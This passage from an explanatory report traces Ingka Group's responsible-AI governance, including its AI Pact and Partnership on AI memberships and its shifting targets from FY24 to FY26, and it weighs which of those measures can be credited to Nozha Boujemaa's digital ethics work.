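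Ingka Group also signed the EU AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies that want to apply the AI Act early, and joined the Partnership on AI, a group of more than 100 businesses, charities, universities and media organisations.

Ingka listed AI training among its targets in FY24 but removed it the following year. On *Governance*, its web page for the FY25 results, Ingka states under digital trust, "We do not currently have a target for this material topic." Ingka did not publish the number of AI systems it had assessed, although it had reported 1,699 privacy assessments in FY24.

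Ingka published the FY25 report in January 2026. It planned to add responsible AI to its code of conduct and to join the steering committee of the Partnership on AI's European hub during FY26. If it keeps to its usual timetable, it will report on that year in early 2027. In November 2026 it announced a trial in Germany that uses AI to alter images on a property website to help people imagine a new home.

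### What can be credited to Boujemaa?

The measures most firmly linked to Boujemaa are the plans she herself described in November 2022: the business-wide goals, the data platform and the customer-service trial. These are also among the measures with the least evidence of a result. Ingka's chapters on digital trust and digital ethics from FY22 to FY25 do not mention the trial.

Boujemaa was working on digital ethics at Ingka when the policy appeared in June 2022, and she had coordinated the first draft of the Ethics Guidelines that it follows. It is reasonable to think she led or strongly influenced the work, but Ingka does not say who wrote it. The link to the guidelines is weak evidence on its own, since many European companies would have used them in 2022. In the same report, Ingka listed among its achievements a nomination to co-chair an OECD expert group on trustworthy AI and a place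 on the World Economic Forum's digital trust committee. Boujemaa held both posts, though Ingka did not name her there either.

Her team can be credited with the meetings with 600 leaders, the trial of the risk tool and the new training. She was at Ingka for at least the first five months of that financial year. The team sat on the AI Task Force along with several other departments, and the two chief digital officers represented the stance publicly, so the six commitments should not be attributed to her, even if she was still there in October 2023.

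Boujemaa had no part in the Customer Data Promise, so Ingka's interest in data ethics did not begin with her. The inventory, the bans and the membership of the Partnership on AI came after she left, and the Group Rule on Digital Ethics dates from the financial year in which she may have left. The inventory's risk process may have developed from the tool her team tested in FY23, but Ingka has not described a connection.
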